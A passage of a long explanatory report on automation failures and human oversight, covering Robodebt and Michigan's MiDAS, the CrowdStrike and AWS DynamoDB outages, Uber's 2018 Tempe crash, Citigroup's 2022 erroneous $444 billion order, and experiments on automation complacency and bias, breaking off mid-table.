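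Michigan's accusations were harsher than Australia's. Michigan used MiDAS to declare people guilty of fraud, and the penalty could bring the total they owed to five times the original debt. Under Robodebt, Australia generally claimed that people had been overpaid and added at most 10% to the debt, although many felt accused of cheating. Robodebt reached almost nine times as many people as MiDAS.

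The evidence about what officials knew is also much stronger in Australia. Michigan switched off automatic findings in August 2015, two months after its Auditor General published a critical report. The people who sued alleged that officials had known of the faults and carried on, but an appeals court ruled in favour of the agency's supervisors, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The court held that the claimants had not shown that the procedures broke any clearly established law, which is different from finding the procedures sound. In Australia, the government's lawyers had identified the legal problem before the scheme began, and officials kept it running for nearly three years after the false debts became national news.

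This difference affects which remedies would have worked. Michigan could have avoided many false findings by obtaining weekly wage records and having staff check them before it accused anyone. Australia already had staff doing this kind of work, but the government removed them from the process to save money, so a technical safeguard would have helped only if officials had been willing to leave it in place.

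The Royal Commission therefore made recommendations about institutions as well as software. It recommended that proposals to the Cabinet include any legal advice on whether they needed new legislation, and that the tribunal's successor publish important decisions on benefits. For automated decisions, it recommended a clear way for people to seek review, a plain explanation of how the system works, and publication of the underlying rules so that independent experts could examine them. An outside expert with access to Robodebt's rules could have found the flaw in averaging with a few lines of arithmetic. The Commission also asked the government to consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decision systems.

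## Automatic changes that took down computers worldwide: CrowdStrike in 2024 and Amazon's cloud in 2025

Australia's false debts went on for years. A crashed computer is obvious at once, but an automatic change can still reach millions of machines before anyone reacts. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update that crashed their computers. On 19 October 2025 a program at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other businesses, erased the internet address of one of its main databases. Both companies published technical reports, which are the main evidence of what went wrong inside their systems.

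### How CrowdStrike sent out updates

CrowdStrike's customers install a program called the Falcon sensor on laptops, desktops and servers to detect attacks. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where it can watch programs start and files change. A failure in the kernel can crash the whole computer, whereas Windows can usually close an ordinary program that fails and keep running.

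CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updates the sensor. The first is a new version of the sensor, which contains new code. CrowdStrike tests it, runs it on its own computers, and releases it to early adopters before everyone else. Customers can also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The second is a content update, which is a file of settings, not code, that specifies what suspicious behaviour the existing sensor should look for.

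Attackers keep changing their methods, so CrowdStrike wanted content updates to go out fast. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, told Congress that the company released 10 to 12 every day. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Committee Examines CrowdStrike Processes in First Congressional Hearing* (2024), he said each update had gone to all customers in one session. CrowdStrike therefore staged its rollouts of code but not of these settings updates, although bad settings could also crash a computer. Asked whether AI had decided to launch the faulty update, Meyers said it had not and that the release was part of a standard process.

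### Why the validator passed the update

In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a sensor version that could detect attacks through named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to one another. Content updates supplied the rules for this feature, and each rule could set conditions on several items of data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the feature's definition, which listed 21 items, and the code that collected the data, which supplied only 20.

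The mismatch caused no failures for almost five months because CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases and the rules it released in March and April all had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing item.

On 19 July the company released two more rules, one of which set a specific condition on the 21st item. A program called the Content Validator had checked both rules against the feature's definition, which listed 21 items, and passed them. But on customers' computers, the sensor looked for the 21st item in a list of only 20. It had no check to stop it reading past the end of the list, so it read whatever came next in memory and treated that as the location of some text. That location did not exist, and trying to read from it crashed Windows.

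The validator had checked the update's new rules against a wrong description of the sensor. Some Amazon sellers' price limits had failed in a similar way because of a false delivery charge. A person checking the rules against the same description of the sensor would probably have approved them too. Running them on a single Windows computer would very likely have exposed the fault, because the sensor crashed the next time Windows notified it of activity on a named pipe.

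CrowdStrike said it released the rules without such a test because the feature had passed a stress test in March, its earlier rules had worked, and the company had "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator". The company sent out 10 to 12 updates a day, or about 4,000 a year, and had done so for a decade without an incident like this one, according to *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (Meyers, 2024). That record justified some trust in the validator, but it was little evidence about a feature with only four earlier releases, none of which had used the 21st item. The decision resembles automation complacency, except that the lack of checking was company procedure rather than one operator's habit.

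### 78 minutes to withdraw, days to repair

The update went out at 04:09 UTC, and CrowdStrike withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. It did not affect computers that were offline during that time, or any running Mac or Linux. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, an average of about 110,000 for each minute it was available.

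Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had crashed. A crashed computer had to restart and go online to download the corrected file. Many crashed again before they could connect, because the sensor loads early in start-up to catch malware that also starts early. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) recommended restarting them on a wired network, which connects faster than Wi-Fi. If that failed, somebody had to delete the file by hand, and if the computer was encrypted, they might first need to find a recovery key. Staff could repair a rented cloud server by detaching its disk, attaching it to a working server, deleting the file and moving the disk back. Meanwhile, criminals circulated a fake recovery manual that installed data-stealing software.

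CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on 22 July. About 97% of its Windows sensors were back online by 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July. The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so 99% was close to a full recovery.

The affected devices made up less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. Meyers listed 298 of the 500 largest US companies among CrowdStrike's customers. Airlines cancelled 3,000 flights and delayed 11,800 more, hospitals cancelled operations, and emergency call centres were disrupted, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps*. CyberScoop puts the losses at billions of dollars.

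Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, switched to paper records when 45,000 of its computers crashed. Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage* also cites research published in the medical journal JAMA in 2025 that found network disruptions at 759 hospitals.

### How Amazon's database lost its address

The AWS outage began in Amazon's Northern Virginia region with DynamoDB, a database that customers and many of AWS's own services rely on. To connect to DynamoDB, a program first looks up the database's name in the domain name system (DNS), which converts names into the numeric IP addresses that computers use to reach each other. Without an IP address, the program cannot send its request, even if the database is working normally.

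DynamoDB handles so much traffic that it needs hundreds of load balancers in each region to distribute requests among its servers. AWS often changes how much traffic each load balancer receives, so it uses software to update the DNS records that direct the traffic. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes two programs that do this. The Planner regularly writes a new plan listing the load balancers and their shares of the traffic. The Enactor applies the plan by changing the DNS records. AWS runs three copies of the Enactor in separate locations, all doing the same work, so that the others can continue if one fails.

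Each DynamoDB address has its own lock, and a copy must hold it to change that address's records. The other copies wait and try again. Before a copy starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. After it finishes, it deletes much older plans so that obsolete records do not pile up.

Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, provides an automatically generated transcript of a talk in which Craig Howard, an engineer on DynamoDB, went through the failure. With two of the made-up plan numbers from his talk, the sequence was as follows:

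1. One Enactor confirms that plan 110 is newer than the plan in use and begins to apply it. It fails to get a lock several times in a row and falls far behind.
2. The Planner keeps producing new plans. A second Enactor applies plan 145 to every address and starts to delete much older plans.
3. The first Enactor finally gets the lock for DynamoDB's main address in the region. It does not repeat its check, so it replaces plan 145 with plan 110.
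4. The second Enactor's clean-up deletes plan 110 because it is so old, even though it is now in use. The main address no longer has any IP addresses.

Engineers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process acts first. AWS had considered that an Enactor might apply a slightly old plan. That would normally do no harm, since another Enactor would soon replace the plan with a newer one. But AWS had not expected an Enactor to fall so far behind that its plan was due for deletion.

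The Enactors' next update should still have fixed the empty record. However, each update also saved a link to the plan it was replacing, so that engineers could quickly go back to it. AWS had designed the updates to change the record and save the link together, or do neither. Once the current plan was missing, there was nothing to link to, so every update failed and the software could not repair the record.

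### Why recovery took until the next afternoon

The outage tracker DownDetector received over 11 million reports of problems with services from more than 2,500 companies (Salina Post, 2025). AWS restored the DNS record in just over two and a half hours, but the wider disruption in the region lasted more than 14 hours.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 October, 11:48 pm | DynamoDB's main address loses its IP addresses |
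| 20 October, 12:38 am | Engineers identify the DNS records as the source |
| 2:25 am | Engineers restore the records by hand |
| 5:28 am | AWS can start new virtual servers again, but with limits and network delays |
| 1:50 pm | New virtual servers start and connect normally |
| 2:20 pm | AWS's main disruption ends |
| 21 October, 4:05 am | Engineers restore the last affected clusters of Redshift, a data-analysis service |

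The team responsible for the DNS software received hundreds of alarms, and its engineers took 15 minutes to find the one that pointed directly to the cause. Howard remarked that companies often respond to an outage by adding another alarm, which can make the next large outage harder to diagnose. The plans had long random identifiers, which tired engineers struggled to tell apart in the middle of the night. AWS had rehearsed for DNS failures, but many of its repair tools relied on the Enactor working. Engineers could have restored the records without those tools, but they fixed some of the tools first because that sped up the repair.

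By the time DynamoDB was back, the outage had broken other AWS systems. Virtual servers that were already running kept working, but AWS had trouble starting new ones. The system that manages AWS's physical servers checks in with each of them every few minutes, and these checks depended on DynamoDB. A physical server that misses its checks cannot host new virtual servers until the management system reconnects to it.

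When DynamoDB returned, the management system tried to reconnect to a huge number of servers at once. The work took so long that attempts timed out before they finished, then went back into the queue and added to the load. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 am, after trying several other remedies, its engineers limited incoming work and began restarting parts of the management system, which cleared the queues. A second backlog then left new virtual servers without network connections.

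Those missing connections also set off an automatic safeguard in AWS's load balancers, which stop sending traffic to equipment that fails a health check. Some equipment failed only because its network settings had not arrived yet. As the results alternated between pass and fail, the software kept removing working capacity and putting it back. The extra load slowed the health checks, so the software took still more capacity out of service. At 9:36 am engineers switched off the automatic removal, and the connection errors stopped.

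Redshift took longest to recover because its own software tried to replace servers whose login credentials had expired during the outage. AWS could not start the replacements, so the affected clusters stayed unavailable.

The website where customers ask AWS for help also failed. It switched to another region as designed, but the system that checks customers' accounts responded with wrong information, so the site locked out legitimate customers. AWS had designed the site to bypass that system only if it failed to respond.

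### A bad change and a bad combination

CrowdStrike's crash had a single trigger, a file that was already wrong when the company released it. The AWS outage instead came from a combination of programs that each followed their rules, as the two booksellers' pricing programs had done. Plan 110 had been a good plan when the Planner wrote it, and deleting old plans was routine.

If those rules had required an Enactor to repeat its check just before changing an address, it would probably have rejected plan 110. After the outage, AWS engineers built a formal model of the system, a mathematical description that lets a computer work through the possible sequences of events. They found that the original design had been correct and that small later changes to the code had introduced the race. A formal model of the first version would therefore have revealed the problem only if AWS had kept it up to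 date.

Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) lists five features that contributed to the failure, including the extra Enactors, the clean-up and the saved link, and notes that AWS added them all to improve reliability. This supports Perrow's argument that safety devices can add danger by adding complexity. It does not show that AWS would have been better off without these features, because nobody has counted the outages they prevented.

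The two failures also required different kinds of repair. CrowdStrike had damaged millions of separate computers, and customers had to repair many of them one by one. AWS had damaged a single record that everyone shared, so restoring it fixed DynamoDB for all customers within minutes. That shared dependence had also let the failure spread to many other services.

### Staged rollout and other changes

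Releasing updates in stages is the most direct way to limit the damage from a bad one. If CrowdStrike had first sent its file to 1% of the computers it eventually reached, and had stopped when those crashed, about 85,000 would have been affected instead of 8.5 million. The repricing company Informed limited its 2018 fault to about 200 users this way.

CrowdStrike now tests every new rule before release and sends it first to a small trial group, then to larger and larger groups, which it calls rings. It waits after each stage to check for crashes, false alarms and slow performance, and withdraws the rule if it finds any. Customers can delay updates on their most important machines. Meyers told Congress that the phased release and added testing were the company's main change. CrowdStrike also fixed the mismatch, added the missing check for reading past the end of a list, and made the validator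 reject rules that use more data than the sensor supplies.

Releasing updates in stages means that computers in the last ring get new protection later than they did before. It also catches only faults that appear during an early stage, which Knight Capital's did not. CrowdStrike's faulty rule would have been easy to catch because it crashed computers so quickly.

The AWS fault would have been much harder to catch with a staged rollout because it depended on rare timing. The same software ran in every region without failing until one Enactor fell far behind. Howard said ordinary automated tests might run a million times without producing the sequence. Being able to switch the software off was the more useful precaution. AWS finished disabling it worldwide at 5:38 am on 20 October, because the same race could have occurred in any region. The existing DNS records continued to work, although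 AWS could not easily add capacity. Engineers had a tested fix by 22 October and released it in stages, starting with one region on 24 October and reaching all of them by 28 October.

AWS also promised a hard limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. The limit would apply even if the checks were wrong. The company said it would test how its server-management system recovers from an outage, and would slow incoming work when queues grow too long.

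Howard described a larger change, still under way, that divides DynamoDB into isolated units called cells, each with its own DNS software, so that one bad update cannot affect a whole region. AWS cannot finish this work until customers update their own software. Howard also considered sending routine changes through a slower process. Most new plans only adjusted capacity or traffic, which could wait for hours, and with fewer plans in circulation the race would not have occurred. But AWS would then rarely use its fast process and might discover in an emergency that it no longer worked. Bainbridge had described the same problem with operators who rarely take manual control.

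Neither company removed the underlying dependence. AWS rejected doing without DNS because it would have had to rebuild much of what DNS does. CrowdStrike kept part of its sensor in the kernel. Representative Laurel Lee asked Meyers whether that was necessary, since a fault outside the kernel would do less damage. He said running in the kernel was the most effective way to keep attackers from disabling the product, but did not say it was the only way.

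### Evidence on the changes so far

There is little public evidence on whether these changes have helped. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes the new release system and a feature that detects repeated crashes and puts the computer into safe mode without human help. This feature addresses the slowest part of the 2024 recovery. But the article doesn't report how many bad updates the early release stages have stopped, or how often the feature has restored a computer. Those figures would be more informative than the absence of another worldwide crash, because CrowdStrike had already gone a decade without one before July 2024.

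AWS has committed to publishing a summary of every outage with broad and significant customer impact. In July 2026, the October 2025 outage was the most recent on its list. Nine months is too short to show much about failures this rare, and the list omits smaller outages and any that the new limits prevented.

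## People who were there to catch the error: Uber's test driver in 2018 and Citigroup's trader in 2022

Uber and Citigroup relied on a person to catch errors, whereas CrowdStrike and AWS relied mainly on software to check their changes. Uber employed drivers to sit behind the wheel of its self-driving test cars and take over in an emergency. Citigroup's trading software asked traders to confirm unusual orders before it sent them on. One of Uber's drivers failed to prevent a fatal crash in 2018, and a Citigroup trader confirmed an enormous order by mistake in 2022.

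### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. KPBS (2019) identified her as Elaine Herzberg, aged 49. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own driving system, which used cameras, radar and lidar (laser distance measurement). The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had to watch the road, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, and take over if a collision was likely.

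The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | It reclassifies her as an unknown object |
| 4.2 | It reclassifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | It switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
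| 2.6 | It reclassifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It reclassifies her as an unknown object, partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It reclassifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and begins a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, and the system sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel |

The system predicted an object's path from its category and its previous positions. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Each time it changed Herzberg's category, it discarded her previous positions. It therefore kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the next lane, when she was walking across the road.

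The system could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified that person as a pedestrian, which it never did with Herzberg. Uber knew that people crossed there and trained its drivers to watch for them. Several drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered such people.

Uber built in the one-second delay because its system sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, and the company did not want the car to brake violently for them. When avoiding a collision would take harder braking than the software allowed, the car held off for a second so that the system could check the hazard or the driver could take over. The driver got no alert when the delay began. If the car still could not avoid the collision a second later, the system would sound an alarm and slow the car gently, but would not brake hard to make the impact less severe.

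Streetsblog (2019) criticised the software for giving Vasquez only 0.2 seconds' warning, but removing the delay alone would not have saved Herzberg from a serious impact, because the software also limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, a car that started braking within those limits 1.2 seconds before impact would still have hit her at more than 30 mph, instead of 39 mph. By then, the system had already lost 4.4 seconds by failing to work out where she was going.

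### What the driver was looking at

Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. A camera inside the car showed that she had spent 34% of the time the car was moving, or nearly 11 minutes, looking towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look away from the road lasted 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

The test driver told investigators that she had been paying attention to the tablet that displayed information from the driving system, but its records showed that she had not touched it. Records from a video service showed that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that she had been looking at her personal phone, although the camera did not show the phone. Her lawyers later argued that she had only been listening to the show and was looking at work messages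 on another phone.

An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, by the NTSB's estimate, and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. Vasquez had shown about 19 minutes earlier that she could respond to a clear alarm. The system warned her that it was switching itself off, and she took control three seconds later. That incident was also a recent reminder that the system needed supervision.

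She had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and cited research, including laboratory experiments, in which people monitored reliable machines poorly. Complacency does not fully explain why she streamed a television show at work, against a company rule she knew, but streaming would have been much harder if she had needed to intervene often.

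### The safeguards Uber removed

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over, and the other recorded anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then introduced the tablet, which made recording simpler, and gave both jobs to the driver, who now had to look away from the road occasionally to use it. With one person per car, the company could run more cars. The NTSB objected that the second person could also have spotted hazards and reminded the driver to pay attention.

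Uber could have used the cameras in its cars to check on drivers, but it rarely reviewed the recordings unless somebody reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, but these were weak evidence of how closely she watched the road.

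The Volvo also came with automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, varying Herzberg's walking speed and angle. Its braking system prevented the collision in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three.

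The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, reproduced the crash with a real XC90 and a moving dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. Uber later changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo on the braking conflict so that both systems could run together.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London business wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. A tool for putting such baskets together was unavailable, so the trader entered this one directly into Citigroup's order system. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority describes what happened next.

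The order form had one field for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader wanted a $58 million basket but typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the software created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

The trader then checked the value on the screen, but chose a field that depended on an outside data feed, which was not working. Without a price from the feed, the software used -1, multiplied it by 58 million and displayed -58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected, so the mistake looked correct. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

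#### The 711 warnings

At 08:56 the software displayed a single pop-up with 711 warnings, only 18 of which were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises large banks and investment firms, 65 of the warnings concerned hard limits and the other 646 were soft warnings. The trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and overrode all the soft warnings with one click without reading the whole list.

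The most useful warning, at the bottom of the list, was for Citigroup's soft limit of $100 million on a basket's total value. The order was more than 4,000 times that limit, but the software could not calculate the total without the missing data, so the warning showed only that the value could not be found.

The software did not require traders to scroll through all 711 lines, which took up about 40 screens. Such a requirement might have slowed this trader down without revealing the mistake, because the lines did not include the total.

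The number of warnings is only part of the explanation, because a much simpler pop-up followed. It showed 291 orders worth about $196 billion in total, and the trader clicked "OK". The regulators do not explain why the trader missed this figure. The trader had just checked the value and seen the expected number, and may have treated the confirmation as a formality.

Citigroup also had evidence that traders had become used to dismissing warnings. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk closed a similar pop-up and later explained that traders often saw it because of problems with market data. This warning was genuine. A software update had mistakenly applied price limits to the firm's own trades, causing a small loss. Three months earlier, Citigroup's internal auditors had found that nobody in its European business was monitoring whether traders had good reasons to override soft warnings.

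#### What the limits blocked

The hard limits applied to each share order separately. They blocked any order worth more than $2 billion or for more than 200 million shares, which removed over half of the basket's value. Other controls stopped more of it after the trader had confirmed the order:

| Stage | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Original basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Blocked by hard limits | 58 | $248 billion |
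| Sent to the automated trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected by that system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times what the trader had intended. The total wasn't higher partly because the trading program was designed to spread the orders over the rest of the day. Even so, the program sold an average of about $100 million a minute, which left little time for anyone to notice the error.

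A hard limit on the total value of a basket would have stopped every order before it reached the trading system. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, and it was set at $4 billion by 2022, but the firm had never introduced it in London.

Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, and had not reviewed it since. FINRA has found the same weakness at US brokers.

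#### Fourteen minutes to cancel

Trading began at 08:56:40. Within five minutes, an index of European shares outside Britain had fallen just over 4% from its previous close, although the drop lasted only a few minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million. The regulators wrote that the fall "coincided with" the sales, but did not attribute all of it to them. The holiday may have made the fall larger, since fewer people usually trade on holidays.

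Citigroup had people watching for faulty orders, but they did not stop this one. The team that normally monitored the desk was on leave, and another team was covering. The trading system sent this team 284 alerts, one for each unusually large order. Like Knight's staff with their warning emails, the team did not act on them. It was busy with clients' questions about the falling market, and it phoned other desks and read the news to find out why the market was falling. A separate group received only eight of 234 alerts about suspended orders, because its software had filtered out the rest. The group emailed a warning 20 minutes after the problem was over.

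The trader found the mistake at 09:07 while checking a different screen. The screen should have shown the desk gaining about $1.1 billion of exposure to rising prices from the client's trade, but it showed $800 million in the opposite direction, and the figure was growing quickly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30, nearly 14 minutes after trading began. Regulators called the trader's typing mistake the immediate cause of the incident, but the trader also found the error and stopped it before any of Citigroup's monitoring teams did.

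### Too little to do and too much to read

Vasquez had almost nothing to do for long periods, and the only alarm before the crash came too late. More to do or more frequent feedback could have helped her stay alert. The trader received hundreds of warnings at once, most of them about individual orders rather than the size of the whole basket. The trader needed fewer warnings, with the basket's total value at the top.

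After the crash, Uber installed a camera that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds. This checks whether the driver is doing the job before an emergency arises. Citigroup's order system did not measure traders' attention, although it could have recorded how quickly they dismissed warnings, since a trader who clears 711 lines in a few seconds has not read them.

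Both companies already had access to an automatic safeguard that did not depend on a person's attention. Uber had Volvo's emergency braking, and Citigroup had the basket limit in New York. Uber gave a technical reason for switching off the emergency braking, but it then relied more on the driver and removed the second person from the car. Citigroup added the missing limit within two weeks of the error.

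Hard limits cannot completely replace soft warnings, because firms must set them high enough to allow the largest legitimate trades. Citigroup's new hard limit for baskets in London is $4 billion, which would not stop a trader who typed an extra zero and turned a $58 million basket into a $580 million one. The soft limit of $100 million would trigger a warning, but only a trader who read it would be likely to catch the mistake.

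### Blaming the last person in the chain

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and supervise the driving system because she was looking at her phone throughout the trip. The contributing factors were Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of drivers and its failure to address their complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The NTSB investigates causes and does not decide legal liability.

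In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already reached a settlement with members of Herzberg's family. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

British regulators held the company responsible instead. The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. *Enforcement Watch*, by the law firm Foot Anstey, gives the total as £61,646,200. Neither regulator's notice names the trader. The case was the PRA's first enforcement action under its rules on automated trading, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA.

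The difference partly reflects the rules that applied. British financial firms must have effective controls against mistaken orders, so regulators could penalise Citigroup for lacking them. Arizona had a law against watching video while driving, but it did not require Uber to submit a safety plan before testing a car with a driver on board. A prosecutor could therefore cite a specific rule for drivers much more easily than one for companies that test self-driving cars.

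The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Vasquez fits this description only in part. She had been trained for this situation, she had a wheel, a brake and a clear view of Herzberg, and the NTSB found that she would have had time to react if she had been watching. These facts support holding her responsible for her own conduct.

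They do not explain why Uber should have escaped prosecution. The company designed the car to depend on one person's attention, although it knew other drivers had used their phones. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice-chairman, wrote that the crash was "predictable and avoidable". He attributed automation complacency to Uber as well as to Vasquez, because the company had dropped the second person when testing seemed to be going well. But a criminal case against a company is harder to prove, since many people may have made the relevant decisions and none of them was in the car.

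Uber had already dismissed nine people for breaking its rule against using phones. Punishment may discourage other drivers, but Uber's later changes did not rely on it alone. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it had put a second person back in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and limited its cars to 25 mph. It had also removed the one-second delay and changed the software to remember an object's earlier positions when its category changed. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg without the driver's help.

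## Experiments on complacency and automation bias, 1993 to 2026

In an experiment, researchers can expose many people to the same failure and change one thing at a time, such as how often the machine errs. Accidents can't be rerun this way, so nobody can test whether the test driver in Tempe would have kept her eyes on the road in a less reliable car. The early experiments used simulated aircraft, and a recent one used an AI coding agent.

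### Constant and varying reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave 40 people a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand. An automatic routine checked the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and the participants had to catch any it missed. The routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, for some participants, and alternated between the two every ten minutes for the others.

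After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine with constant reliability caught far fewer of its failures than people using one whose reliability kept changing. The constant group included people whose routine was always poor, so carelessness caused by good machines does not fully explain the result. Wiener and Curry had guessed in 1980 that operators of a machine that often fails would stay alert. The experiment suggests that frequent failures may not be enough to keep operators alert if the machine's reliability stays constant.

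The researchers also tested people who had only the monitoring to do. These people detected the routine's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. So the failures were easy enough to see, and people missed them mainly when they also had to attend to steering and fuel. People at work usually have other tasks too, since businesses automate a task largely so that the person who did it can do something else.

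### When the aid is silent or wrong

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a computer aid with people who had none, whereas the 1993 experiment compared different kinds of automation. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the 1999 study in detail.

Eighty students learned to use a simplified flight display. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half also had an aid that announced each of these events and which button to press. The researchers told this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always right. Each session had 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, missed six and gave a wrong instruction for six.

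Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce (omission errors), while students without it missed only 3% of the same events. The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong instructions (commission errors), even though the correct information was on the same screen. Only one followed none of the six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

On the other 88 events, the aid helped. The averages in Skitka's report give this balance, in which the unaided score for the last six events comes from subtracting the other two scores from the total:

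| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Skitka and colleagues wrote in their abstract that unaided participants outperformed those with the aid. That is true of the 12 events on which the aid failed. Aided participants got about six fewer of those events right but about 11 more of the others, so they did better over the whole session.

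This balance counts every mistake equally. The aid would have left its users worse off if each mistake on the 12 faulty events had done more than about 1.8 times the harm of a mistake on any other event. In a cockpit or a bank, the rare event that a machine gets wrong can easily be that much more serious than a routine one. The aid would also have stopped being worthwhile if it had failed on about 20% of events instead of 12%, assuming people behaved the same way.

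Students underestimated the aid's reliability and still followed it into mistakes, so blind faith in it does not explain the results well. The aid announced 94% of events, and 94% of its instructions were correct, but students on average put both figures at about 82%. Students who agreed that the aid had let them off-load responsibility tended to follow more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). However, they answered after the session and may partly have been explaining their own mistakes.

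Trained pilots made errors similar to those of students at a simple display. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit's alert display showed a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that a real fire would show up on five other indicators. Nearly all of them shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

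In a 1998 simulator study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots were likely to "remember" expected signs that had not been there. An operator who is asked after an accident what they checked may therefore sincerely report a check that never happened.

### Training, a second person and accountability

Organisations often respond to such errors by telling staff to be more careful or by adding a second person. Skitka tested both remedies with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Both students in a pair had to watch for events. The pilot also pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot had to solve multiplication problems at the same time.

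The students received one of three kinds of training. For half of them, the word "Verify" also appeared with every instruction from the aid.

| What the training told students | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| They must check them | 3.31 |
| They must check them, because people tend to rely on such aids too much and make two typical kinds of error | 2.59 |

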